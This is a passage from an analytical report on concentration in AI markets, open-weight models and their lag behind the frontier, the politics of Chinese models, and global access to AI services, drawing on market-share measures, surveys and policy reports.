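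Cloud computing looks less concentrated, but general cloud shares include much ordinary storage and web hosting. For AI, a more useful measure would be who owns the specialized machines, since owners decide who may rent them and can use them to train their own models. Investment is a rough guide to ownership. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, still considered compute the most significant bottleneck two years after their first assessment of the industry.

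In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculated that the HHI for model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to a rise from 2.2 effective firms to 4.8. This is a bigger improvement than Menlo's data would suggest, but Du drew partly on data from OpenRouter, whose customers switch easily. An HHI of 2,086 is still above the current threshold for a highly concentrated market, though it would have been below the 2010 threshold.

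Applications seem to be the most open layer. Tully and colleagues estimate that startups took 63% of companies' spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier. In coding, for example, the startup Cursor won customers from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot by adding features faster and letting developers choose among models. But established firms still held 56% of the market for software that manages data and connects it to models.

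Startups' 63% share doesn't measure concentration, because one startup could hold all of it. Some of the leading applications also come from companies that sell models. Menlo's largest category is general-purpose assistants, led by ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot. Independent application developers may therefore buy their models from a direct competitor.

### Shareholdings and supply deals

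The HHI treats every company as independent, but AI companies own parts of one another. *The New York Times* reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. If Google raises its prices and a customer leaves for Anthropic, Google loses the sale but has a claim on part of Anthropic's profit from that customer. Losing customers to Anthropic therefore costs Google a little less, even if Google has no influence over Anthropic.

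The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop extended the HHI in 2000 to cover such cases. If a firm with share *a* owns a fraction *f* of a rival with share *b*, without controlling it, the index rises by *f* × *a* × *b*. On Menlo's market-share figures, Google's stake adds 0.14 × 21 × 40, or about 118 points, if it was still 14% that November. A full merger of the two companies would add 2 × 21 × 40, or 1,680. Even so, a merger that added 118 points to such a concentrated market would meet the agencies' test for presumed harm.

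This adjustment works only for links between competitors in the same market. Many of the links in AI are between companies at different layers of the industry, and no version of the HHI measures those. Demirer and colleagues note that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud business its primary training partner. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers, so it is Anthropic's investor, supplier and distributor. A customer can also own part of its supplier. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as part of a deal in which OpenAI would buy AMD's chips.

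These deals can also help competition. A young company can rarely pay for a large cluster out of its revenue, so without outside money there might be fewer model developers. Anthropic sells through Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Amazon's, so no single distributor can cut it off from all its customers. But a supplier with a stake in one developer could give it chips or computing time on better terms than its rivals get. The OECD warns more generally that firms operating at several layers can favour and bundle their own products, even while model prices are falling.

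### Entry and changes of leader

An HHI measures concentration at one moment, and comparing HHIs over time doesn't show whether companies have changed places, because the index is calculated only from the sizes of their shares. Menlo estimates that in 2023 OpenAI had 50% of US companies' spending on models, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives an HHI of at least 2,693. Two years later the minimum was almost the same, at 2,770, although OpenAI had lost nearly half its share and Anthropic had overtaken it.

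*Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes tracking competition with a dashboard of six indices. They cover how much market power firms have, whether new firms enter and grow, how much firms innovate, how often their market positions change, how easily customers switch, and whether firms can get the inputs they need. Aoki, who is affiliated with the Japan Fair Trade Commission, would vary the weights by technology and over time. In AI, for example, access to chips might deserve more weight while chips are scarce.

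The industry's case that competition is strong relies mostly on such measures. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, commissioned a report from the consultancy RBB Economics. In its summary, CCIA (2026) cites new entrants, frequent changes of leader, falling prices and customers who use several models, and concludes that watching the market is better than broad early regulation. It also says that the three largest US developers' share of traffic on one developer gateway fell from about 72% to 29% in the year to June 2026.

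Many companies have entered the AI industry. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 in about a year. But of the 85 model developers they counted by December 2025, only 10 made closed models, and that number hadn't changed since April. The open developers add independent sources of AI, although many of their models trail the frontier. Aoki's index covers scaling as well as entry because a company that enters and stays tiny puts little pressure on the leaders.

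How often the leader changes depends on whether one counts models or companies. CCIA says the top place on a popular coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months. Tully and colleagues say Anthropic led the coding leaderboards for 18 months from June 2024. The sources may be using different leaderboards, but both statements could be true of the same one, since a company that replaces its own best model changes the leading model without changing the leading company.

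For concentration risk, changes of company matter much more than changes of model, because a company that keeps replacing its own leading model remains in control. Demirer and colleagues found both kinds of change in demand. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mostly took users from earlier Sonnet models, but Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The OECD finds that eight developers now offer the best available performance at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and that a model usually keeps that position for only a few months.

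### Switching and using several models

CCIA reports that 78% of companies use at least two families of models and 59% use at least three. Using several suppliers, which economists call multihoming, protects customers if one supplier raises its price or breaks down. In *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) observe that consumers multihome too, whereas most people used only the default web browser. They think multihoming makes one company less likely to win the whole market.

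A company can use several models and still depend on one. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. If every customer in a market did 90% of its work on the same leading model and 10% on the same rival, the HHI would be 8,200 even though every customer was multihoming. Demirer and colleagues interpret the pattern as experimentation. Still, a company that has already connected a second model to its software can probably switch to it faster than one that has not.

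The direct way to measure switching is to watch what customers do when a better or cheaper option appears. In mid-2025, closed models still handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, though open models reached about 90% of their performance at a fraction of the price. A study cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* estimated that moving suitable work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the world economy. By the following July, the four leading US laboratories' closed models were down to 23% of OpenRouter's tokens. Developers did switch, but it took them a while even on a platform built for switching. A bank that has spent months testing one model for a regulated task would presumably take longer.

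### Prices and margins

AI has become much cheaper for a given level of performance. CCIA says the price of performance comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell from about $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to $0.40 by the end of 2025. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for the whole market fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A customer's total bill may still rise, because agents use many more tokens for each task.

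Even a monopolist usually lowers its price when its costs fall, so falling prices alone don't show that competition is strong. A more direct measure of market power is the price-cost margin, also called the Lerner index: (price − marginal cost) / price. If a company charges $10 per million tokens and processing another million costs it $4, the margin is 0.6. If the cost then falls to $1 and the price to $5, customers pay half as much, but the margin rises to 0.8.

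AI companies rarely publish the cost of serving one more request, so outsiders usually can't calculate their margins and have to look for other evidence. Even a known margin would have to be interpreted carefully, because a developer also has to recover training costs from it, and a company with a margin of 0.8 could still lose money every year.

Economists can also estimate margins using the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. In a standard model where rival firms choose how much of an identical product to sell, the average margin equals the HHI divided by 10,000 and then by the elasticity. With an HHI of 2,770 and an elasticity of 1, the average margin would be about 0.28. If customers were twice as sensitive to price, it would be 0.14. AI models aren't identical, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why the HHI alone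 isn't enough to measure how much power sellers have over prices.

The available estimates of elasticity are hard to use for this purpose. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06. With that elasticity and an HHI of 2,770, the formula gives a margin above 4, but a margin can't exceed 1 unless marginal cost is negative. The estimate is probably too low because the study compares different models, and better models cost more but also attract more users, which hides much of the effect of price.

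Demirer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing companies that host the same model on the same days. They find a short-run elasticity just above 1. That seems low for copies of the same weights, but the hosts differ greatly in speed, which may matter more to some developers than a small saving. The estimate covers only competition among hosts of the same model, so it doesn't show how many customers Anthropic would lose if it raised its prices.

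Price data suggest that developers compete fiercely on price for older and open models but much less at the frontier, where they compete mainly on quality. Weighted by usage, the prices of open models on OpenRouter changed in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Most closed models kept their launch price until the developer replaced them, and open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence. Du finds that prices for cheap models halved roughly every 1.1 years, while prices for flagship models followed no clear downward trend. *State of AI* similarly concludes that cheap open models handle large volumes of less valuable work, while developers of closed models keep pricing power where mistakes are expensive.

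### Four possible markets

These measurements can help show which of the four markets Gahntz describes is emerging. In "Generic AI", models are cheap and interchangeable, and Gahntz expects most of the value to go to applications and distribution. In "Brent Crude AI", value goes to infrastructure, and in "Specialized Frontiers" it goes to companies with data that nobody else has. "Big AI", with its few expensive, distinctive models, is the only scenario in which the leading laboratories would justify their present valuations.

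How often customers switch models and how much prices differ show how interchangeable models are. If closed models lost customers whenever an open one matched their scores, models would be close to commodities. OpenRouter's traffic moved in that direction between 2025 and 2026, but in Menlo's survey the share of open models among US companies fell from 19% to 11% in a year. The number of new developers reaching the frontier shows how much capital matters. On OpenRouter, the number of closed developers stayed at 10 for most of 2025, while the number of open developers multiplied. The evidence so far fits "Big AI" for large companies buying the best models and something nearer to "Generic AI" for developers doing routine work.

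Gahntz recommends some policies regardless of which market emerges, including making it easier to leave a cloud provider, requiring systems to work together and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. Competition among models would not by itself reduce chip suppliers' market power. If fifty developers split the model market equally but all bought their chips from one company, the HHI would be 200 for models and 10,000 for chips.

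## Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough compute can run the model without the developer's permission. This creates independent operators of AI more directly than any other form of access, which is why many people who worry about concentrated control of AI favor open weights. How independent those operators are depends on what the developer releases, the terms of the release, and whether the developer also releases its next model.

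### From hosted access to full release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) calls the choice between fully open and fully closed a false dichotomy, because developers can share a model in several ways in between. The table runs from least to most open.

| Degree of openness | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers from the model | The weights, and the power to cut users off |
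| Hosted research access | Tools to adjust or inspect the model on the developer's machines | The weights, and the power to end access |
| Gated download | A copy of the weights, for recipients the developer has vetted | The choice of recipients |
| Open weights, restricted license | A copy for anyone, with limits on some commercial uses | A legal claim on some users, plus the training data |
| Open weights, permissive license | A copy that anyone may use, change and sell | The training data and often the training code |
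| Full release | Weights, training code, and the data or a detailed recipe for it | Its staff and machines |

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of "open source", distinguishes open weights from open-source AI in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, although people often call any downloadable model "open source". Its definition requires a data recipe, a description detailed enough for others to assemble similar training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined in August 2026 included one. Full releases do exist. For example, a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

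An open-source license also cannot discriminate between groups of users or lines of business. A license that sets special terms for large cloud companies therefore doesn't qualify, even if everyone else can use the model for free.

### What a holder of the weights can and cannot do

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that it has paid their developers nothing. The messages don't have to pass through Alibaba's computers, and Airbnb's copies would keep working if Alibaba stopped dealing with American companies. If the United States banned Qwen, Airbnb would have to obey, but the ban wouldn't delete existing copies, and companies in other countries could keep using them.

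*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also counts stability as a benefit, since a provider can't change or retire a model that runs on somebody else's machines. Adapting a model also costs far less than building one, and many developers do it. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

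A holder of the weights can't repeat the original training. That would take the data, the staff and the compute, which Seger and colleagues put at $10 million to $100 million for a new model in 2023 and expected to pass $1 billion. Hidden flaws are also hard to rule out without the training data. A company that suspects its model has a secret loyalty can test and inspect its own copy, unlike users of a hosted model, but it can't examine the data the model was trained on.

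People who have a model's weights have no claim on the next version. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024, but it offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only as a service, according to a table of models from the research organization Epoch AI. People who had built products on Llama could keep using the Llama weights they already had.

### The argument that open weights reduce concentration

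Seger and colleagues set out the usual argument that open release gives smaller groups and independent developers influence that would otherwise stay with the major laboratories. Customers who can run a near-frontier model themselves have an alternative if their supplier raises its prices or cuts them off. A group that tried to seize power with AI would face opponents with comparable AI.

This argument works only if released models are close to the frontier, people other than the developer can run them, and developers keep releasing new ones. It also requires that control not simply pass to whoever owns the chips and cloud services.

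### How far behind the frontier open models are

The open-weight lag measures how long ago a closed model first did as well as the best open one. On day *t*:

lag = *t* − first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least *S*

Here *S* is the highest score of any open-weight model available on day *t*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a measure of capability that is meant to be comparable over time. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on September 1. By December 3 no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag was still measured from September 1 and had grown to 93 days.

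The lag is therefore shortest at release. If the next better open model arrives 90 days after Kimi, people using the best open model will have been an average of 64 + 90/2 = 109 days behind in the meantime. The lag also doesn't show how long open developers will need to reach 368, the best closed model's score on December 3.

The lag depends on which date counts as the release. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on October 23. Its weights reached the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model was closed until then, so counting from October 23, which would give a lag of 52 days, uses too early a date.

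Raschka's figures for the lag at release vary a lot, with no clear trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, was 175. An open model can also trail the leader and still beat a model from another leading company. Franzen reported that when K3.1 Pro launched, it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a related index.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. For hacking and computer security, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, with earlier closed models.

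AISI tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. This may mean that open models are worse at long tasks, although AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

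| What the lag covers | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, best open model | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, best American open model | December 3, 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General capability, average | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capability | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |
| Cyber capability | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |

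The lag also depends on whether developers can see a benchmark's questions in advance. Developers can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, or on similar ones, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Private benchmarks limit this by keeping their questions secret. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 trailed by 8 to 10 months on the private ones but only 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

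Some of this difference may come from the testing itself. People who run private benchmarks often use third-party hosts to protect their questions, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is. But the difference also fits Nathan Lambert's view in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American ones do, and that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores.

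How much a lag in months matters also depends on how fast models improve. Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would need. Open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on this measure, and the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If the length doubled every two months, the same lag would mean tasks about 4.6 times as long.

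All these figures compare open models with what the public can use, but companies also have unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had used a model like Fable 5.1 internally for three months before selling it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about five months behind Anthropic at release, not two.

For most business uses, a model that matches the best one from three months ago is a good substitute, so open-weight models are close enough to the best to limit market power. They do much less to limit the power of a group that keeps its best AI to itself, because they lag further behind that AI and nobody outside the group can measure how far.

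### Who can run them

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, nearly 50 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. An operator would need at least six specialized chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each to load the model, and more to serve many users at once.

Smaller models need far less hardware. By Mozilla's count, the best model that runs on one server scores ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that runs on a single GPU scores 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. The lag therefore depends on the user's hardware, and may be three months for a company with a cluster and closer to a year for a person with a good home computer.

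People without the hardware to run a model can pay a company to host it. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), reports that at least ten companies offered Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. It distinguishes companies that run the weights on their own GPUs from resellers, which pass each request on to another company. Only companies that run the weights themselves add to the number of independent operators, because a reseller loses its product if its supplier cuts it off.

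Hosted open models can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and $85 with the older Claude models it used for comparison.

Even so, many developers who use open models don't run them in production, meaning in a product that real users depend on. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a survey that SlashData and Mozilla ran in May 2026 among 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of the developers using open models ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. These figures imply that about 40% of all the developers surveyed had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one.

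Between 53% and 57% of professional developers using open models had reached production, whatever the size of their employer. For closed models, the share rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. SlashData argues that large companies would do better with open models too if money or expertise were the obstacle. It blames a lack of good tools for hosting, upgrading and maintaining open models.

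Stricter rules at large companies could also explain the pattern. The obstacles developers named most often were infrastructure costs (27%) and security, privacy or compliance (26%). Closed providers usually include certified compliance in their service. Only 17% of developers said the models weren't good enough. Either way, the main difficulty is running the models, and higher benchmark scores wouldn't solve it.

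Downloads of open models are also concentrated in a small number of models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of those on the site, account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads each. On average, a model in the top 200 therefore gets roughly 10,000 times as many downloads as one outside it. Developers cannot switch off downloaded copies, so the main danger of this concentration is that a flaw in one popular model would affect many users.

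### Who pays for the next release

Releasing an open model means paying to train it and then giving it away. Lambert argues that economics alone determines the supply of open models, however much people want them, and that it is still unclear which business strategies can support releasing them. Developers still have several reasons to release them.

One reason to release open models is to gain users. Luong describes a loop in which cheap, open Chinese models spread quickly, their users help improve them, and the improvements attract more users. Seger and colleagues point out that a developer can build outsiders' improvements into its own products for free and recruit people who already know its models. Companies that sell other products can also profit. Open models give people a reason to buy Nvidia's chips and rent Amazon's servers, and both companies have released open models.

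Some developers now use their licenses to earn money from open weights. Anyone may download, modify and use Kimi K3, but a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), contrasts a startup that earns $19 million, all from selling access to models, and owes nothing with a cloud giant that has only just begun to offer Kimi and may have to negotiate at once. Alibaba and MiniMax have set revenue thresholds for their best models too. DeepSeek has kept a permissive license for V4-Pro but raised the price of its own hosted service at peak hours.

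Moonshot has asked for up to 30% of what large hosts earn from Kimi K3. At Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens, that would be up to $4.50. Such terms make the largest hosts less independent. They may also help sustain open-weight releases, though they have brought in little money so far.

Lambert expects Chinese developers to run short of money first, perhaps by the end of 2026, and their models to show the effect three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows no such effect, but on that timetable it would be too early to see one.

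Governments could also interrupt the supply. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist. By late August, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating to host Moonshot's model, according to *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026) by the Chinese business column 字母榜.

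### The November 2026 House report

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees in the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees also examined whether those companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). They concluded that no American open model offered the price and performance the market wanted.

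The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee presents open release as a Chinese strategy for making other countries dependent. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state investment funds and subsidized compute help developers bear heavy losses. The chairmen compare Chinese open models to Huawei's network equipment, which many small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment.

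The comparison is partly right. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and told the committees that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. But neither Beijing nor the developer can switch off a model that runs on DoorDash's own servers. The company depends on China mainly for better versions, so tighter licenses and export limits are a more serious threat than a shutoff.

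*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including building an American open-weight program and barring Chinese models from federal contract work. Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how far a ban would set contractors back. On December 3, the best open model was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. A contractor that had to give up Chinese models would fall another 84 days behind.

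The committees also say that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). They cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Moonshot denies a US official's accusation that it built Kimi K3 this way. If the committees are right, open models depend partly on the closed models they compete with, and American companies could slow the open models' progress by blocking distillation. Lambert agrees that distillation helps but doubts that restricting it would decide which side is ahead.

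Releases will probably continue for a while, since developers in both countries have reasons to publish. But the lag would nearly double without one country's companies, and neither that country's government nor the companies' investors have promised to keep supporting open releases.

### Whether control moves to chips and clouds

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West object that open AI doesn't redistribute the most important resources. In a passage that Seger and colleagues quote, they argue that even the most open AI doesn't give people what they need to build a model from scratch, and that developers make significant "editorial" decisions when they build one. Someone who downloads a model inherits those decisions.

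The negotiations over Kimi K3 support this objection. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google paid Moonshot 30% of their revenue from the model, they would keep 70% before costs. The Chinese startup would have weakened American model developers, but the largest cloud companies would get part of the benefit. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, has also acquired Hugging Face, the site where most people find open models.

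Defenders of open weights can reply that dependence on a cloud company is easier to escape than dependence on a closed model's developer. If a host raises its prices, a customer can move the same model to another host, whereas a customer of a closed model may have to switch models and test everything again. But competition among hosts isn't fierce yet. Tencent's news service found that several hosts charged nearly the same for Kimi K3 as Moonshot did, although it had no evidence that Moonshot set their prices.

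Losing a chip supplier also affects a customer more slowly than losing access to a hosted model. A chipmaker can refuse to sell the next generation of chips, but the ones already in the customer's data center normally keep working, whereas the provider of a hosted model can end access within hours.

Open weights let many more people control how they run and adapt AI models, but whoever can afford the compute still controls how the models are built. Supporters often cite Linux, the free operating system that competes with Windows. Seger and colleagues agree that open-source software has spread influence widely, but warn against expecting the same from AI. A programmer can build a new version of Linux on an ordinary computer, while training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster.

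### Misuse and irreversible release

Developers who keep their model weights private can watch for criminals, block their accounts and fix safeguards that fail. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Users can remove the safeguards from their copies, and nobody can make them install a safer version. Seger and colleagues accept that, as of 2023, open release had been beneficial overall, but argue that some future models will be too dangerous to release, at least at first.

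Computer security is the clearest test so far. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users, at about $1,000 per attack. The House report describes breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model.

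It is less clear how much harm open models have added. In October 2026 Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release, and that little had changed in the month since GLM-5.3's weights came out. Then a wave of critical vulnerabilities appeared in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and added that an attacker still has to do much more than find a flaw. By then people were also using closed models to find vulnerabilities, so the wave alone is weak evidence about the effect of open ones.

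Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as gangs can.

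AISI values the lag because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. But a six-month lag also means that anyone trying to resist a dominant AI company has to use models six months behind the best closed ones. A shorter lag would help them but give defenders less time, and no length is obviously best for both groups.

### Tools that no one can switch off

Developers can't recall an open model from anyone who has downloaded it, whether a criminal or a dissident. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes an activist who needs AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a hosted service, the company can read her questions, and a government may demand them or a spy may steal them. Hosted models also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which billions of people don't have. She can avoid these problems by running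 an open model on her own laptop.

Gladstein, who has spent two years helping activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, says that these activists have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organizing protests more securely. This is one person's account, but the privacy argument doesn't depend on it, because software that runs entirely on one computer doesn't have to send anyone's questions elsewhere.

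The benefit depends on hardware. An activist who rents an open model from a host has to trust the host, and Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. Her government can download the same models and run them on far larger machines. It can also block the download site, although people could still share copies on a memory stick. Open weights therefore protect an activist's ability to use AI privately, but they don't make her as powerful as the state.

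### The four questions for open weights

Open release increases the number of actors who can run and modify a model without the leader's permission. It doesn't widen access to chips, and it adds few developers who could train a frontier model themselves.

The leader can't take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. But it can keep the next version closed or attach stricter terms to it, and a government can forbid companies from using the copies they have.

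Having a model's weights does not give anyone the power to block or reverse what the leading laboratory does. A customer can leave and a researcher can expose a flaw, but neither can stop a laboratory from building or deploying a new system.

The effect of an open release fades as the frontier advances. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the frontier grew by 29 days in the 29 days after its release, and only another open release can narrow the gap. Old weights remain useful for routine work, so an open release reduces dependence for longer than it protects against a group with much better AI. It also reduces market power, mostly that of model developers. It may spread wealth a little, because users keep money they would have paid for access, but it gives nobody a share in the companies.

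These indicators track the conditions on which the argument rests:

| Indicator | Recent value | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Current lag of the best open model | 93 days | Closeness to the public frontier |
| Lag on private benchmarks | 8–10 months | Closeness with less training to the test |
| Current lag without Chinese models | 177 days | Reliance on one country's developers |
| Surveyed developers with an open model in production | About 40% | Whether people can put the models to work |
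| Companies offering the leading open model, excluding resellers | Several of the ten or more offering Kimi K3 | Choice of independent operators |
| Revenue above which a host needs a separate agreement | $20 million for Kimi K3 | The developer's remaining hold on large hosts |

If analysts can keep only one measure up to date, the lag on private benchmarks is probably the best choice, because developers can't shorten it much by training on the test. It should be recalculated on a fixed day each month, because an analyst who updates it only when a new open model comes out will always measure it when open models are closest to the frontier.

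## Broad access to AI services

Few people have the hardware to run a strong open model, so most use AI as a service. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. Users need only a phone or a laptop, and they get a better model whenever the company that runs the service upgrades it. But the company sets the prices and rules, and it can close their accounts.

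### Five steps of access

"Access to AI" can mean anything from having an internet connection to earning more because of AI. The table separates five steps.

| Step | Who has reached it | How to measure it | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | People with electricity, a device and the internet | Share of people online | Slow or unreliable connections |
| Affordable account | People who can open an account and pay for it | Price as a share of income | Usage limits on free and cheap plans |
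| Regular use | People who use AI every week or month | Share of people active in a period | How much they use it, and for what |
| Strongest model | People who use the best model on sale | Share of use that runs on it | Better models that the company hasn't released |
| Benefit | People who are better off because they use AI | Comparison with similar people who lack it | Effects on people who don't use AI |

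People normally have to take the first three steps in order. The last two are less closely related, since a shopkeeper may gain more from a free chatbot than a programmer gains from the best model on the market.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the early steps in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and the Global South.

| Share of people | Global North | Global South | North divided by South |
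|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
| Used generative AI, early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

The ratio rises at every step, so several obstacles contribute to the gap. In the Global South, the number of AI users is about 32% of the number of people with digital skills. If skills there rose to the Global North's level and that proportion stayed the same, 22.4% of people would use AI instead of 15.4%, closing 7.0 of the 12.1 percentage points between the two groups. The calculation is rough because Microsoft combined figures from different sources and years, but it suggests that connections and skills explain a little over half of the gap.

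Price remains one obstacle to access. OpenAI has a free plan, but its better plans are expensive for people in poor countries. ChatGPT Pro cost $200 a month when it launched in December 2024, compared with $20 for Plus. A year of Plus at that price costs $240, or about 0.3% of annual output per person in the United States and about 9% in India. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan called Go in India for 399 rupees a month. A year of Go costs about 2% of annual output per person there, but Go has lower limits than Plus, so its subscribers still do not get the best service.

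### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first (凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). The rate was 64.3% in Singapore, 40.6% in South Korea and 24.7% in Japan. For the United Arab Emirates, which ranked first, 凤凰网 gives 70.1%, unchanged from the first quarter, but the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives 73.3%. RYT9 puts the rate in Thailand at 13.4%.

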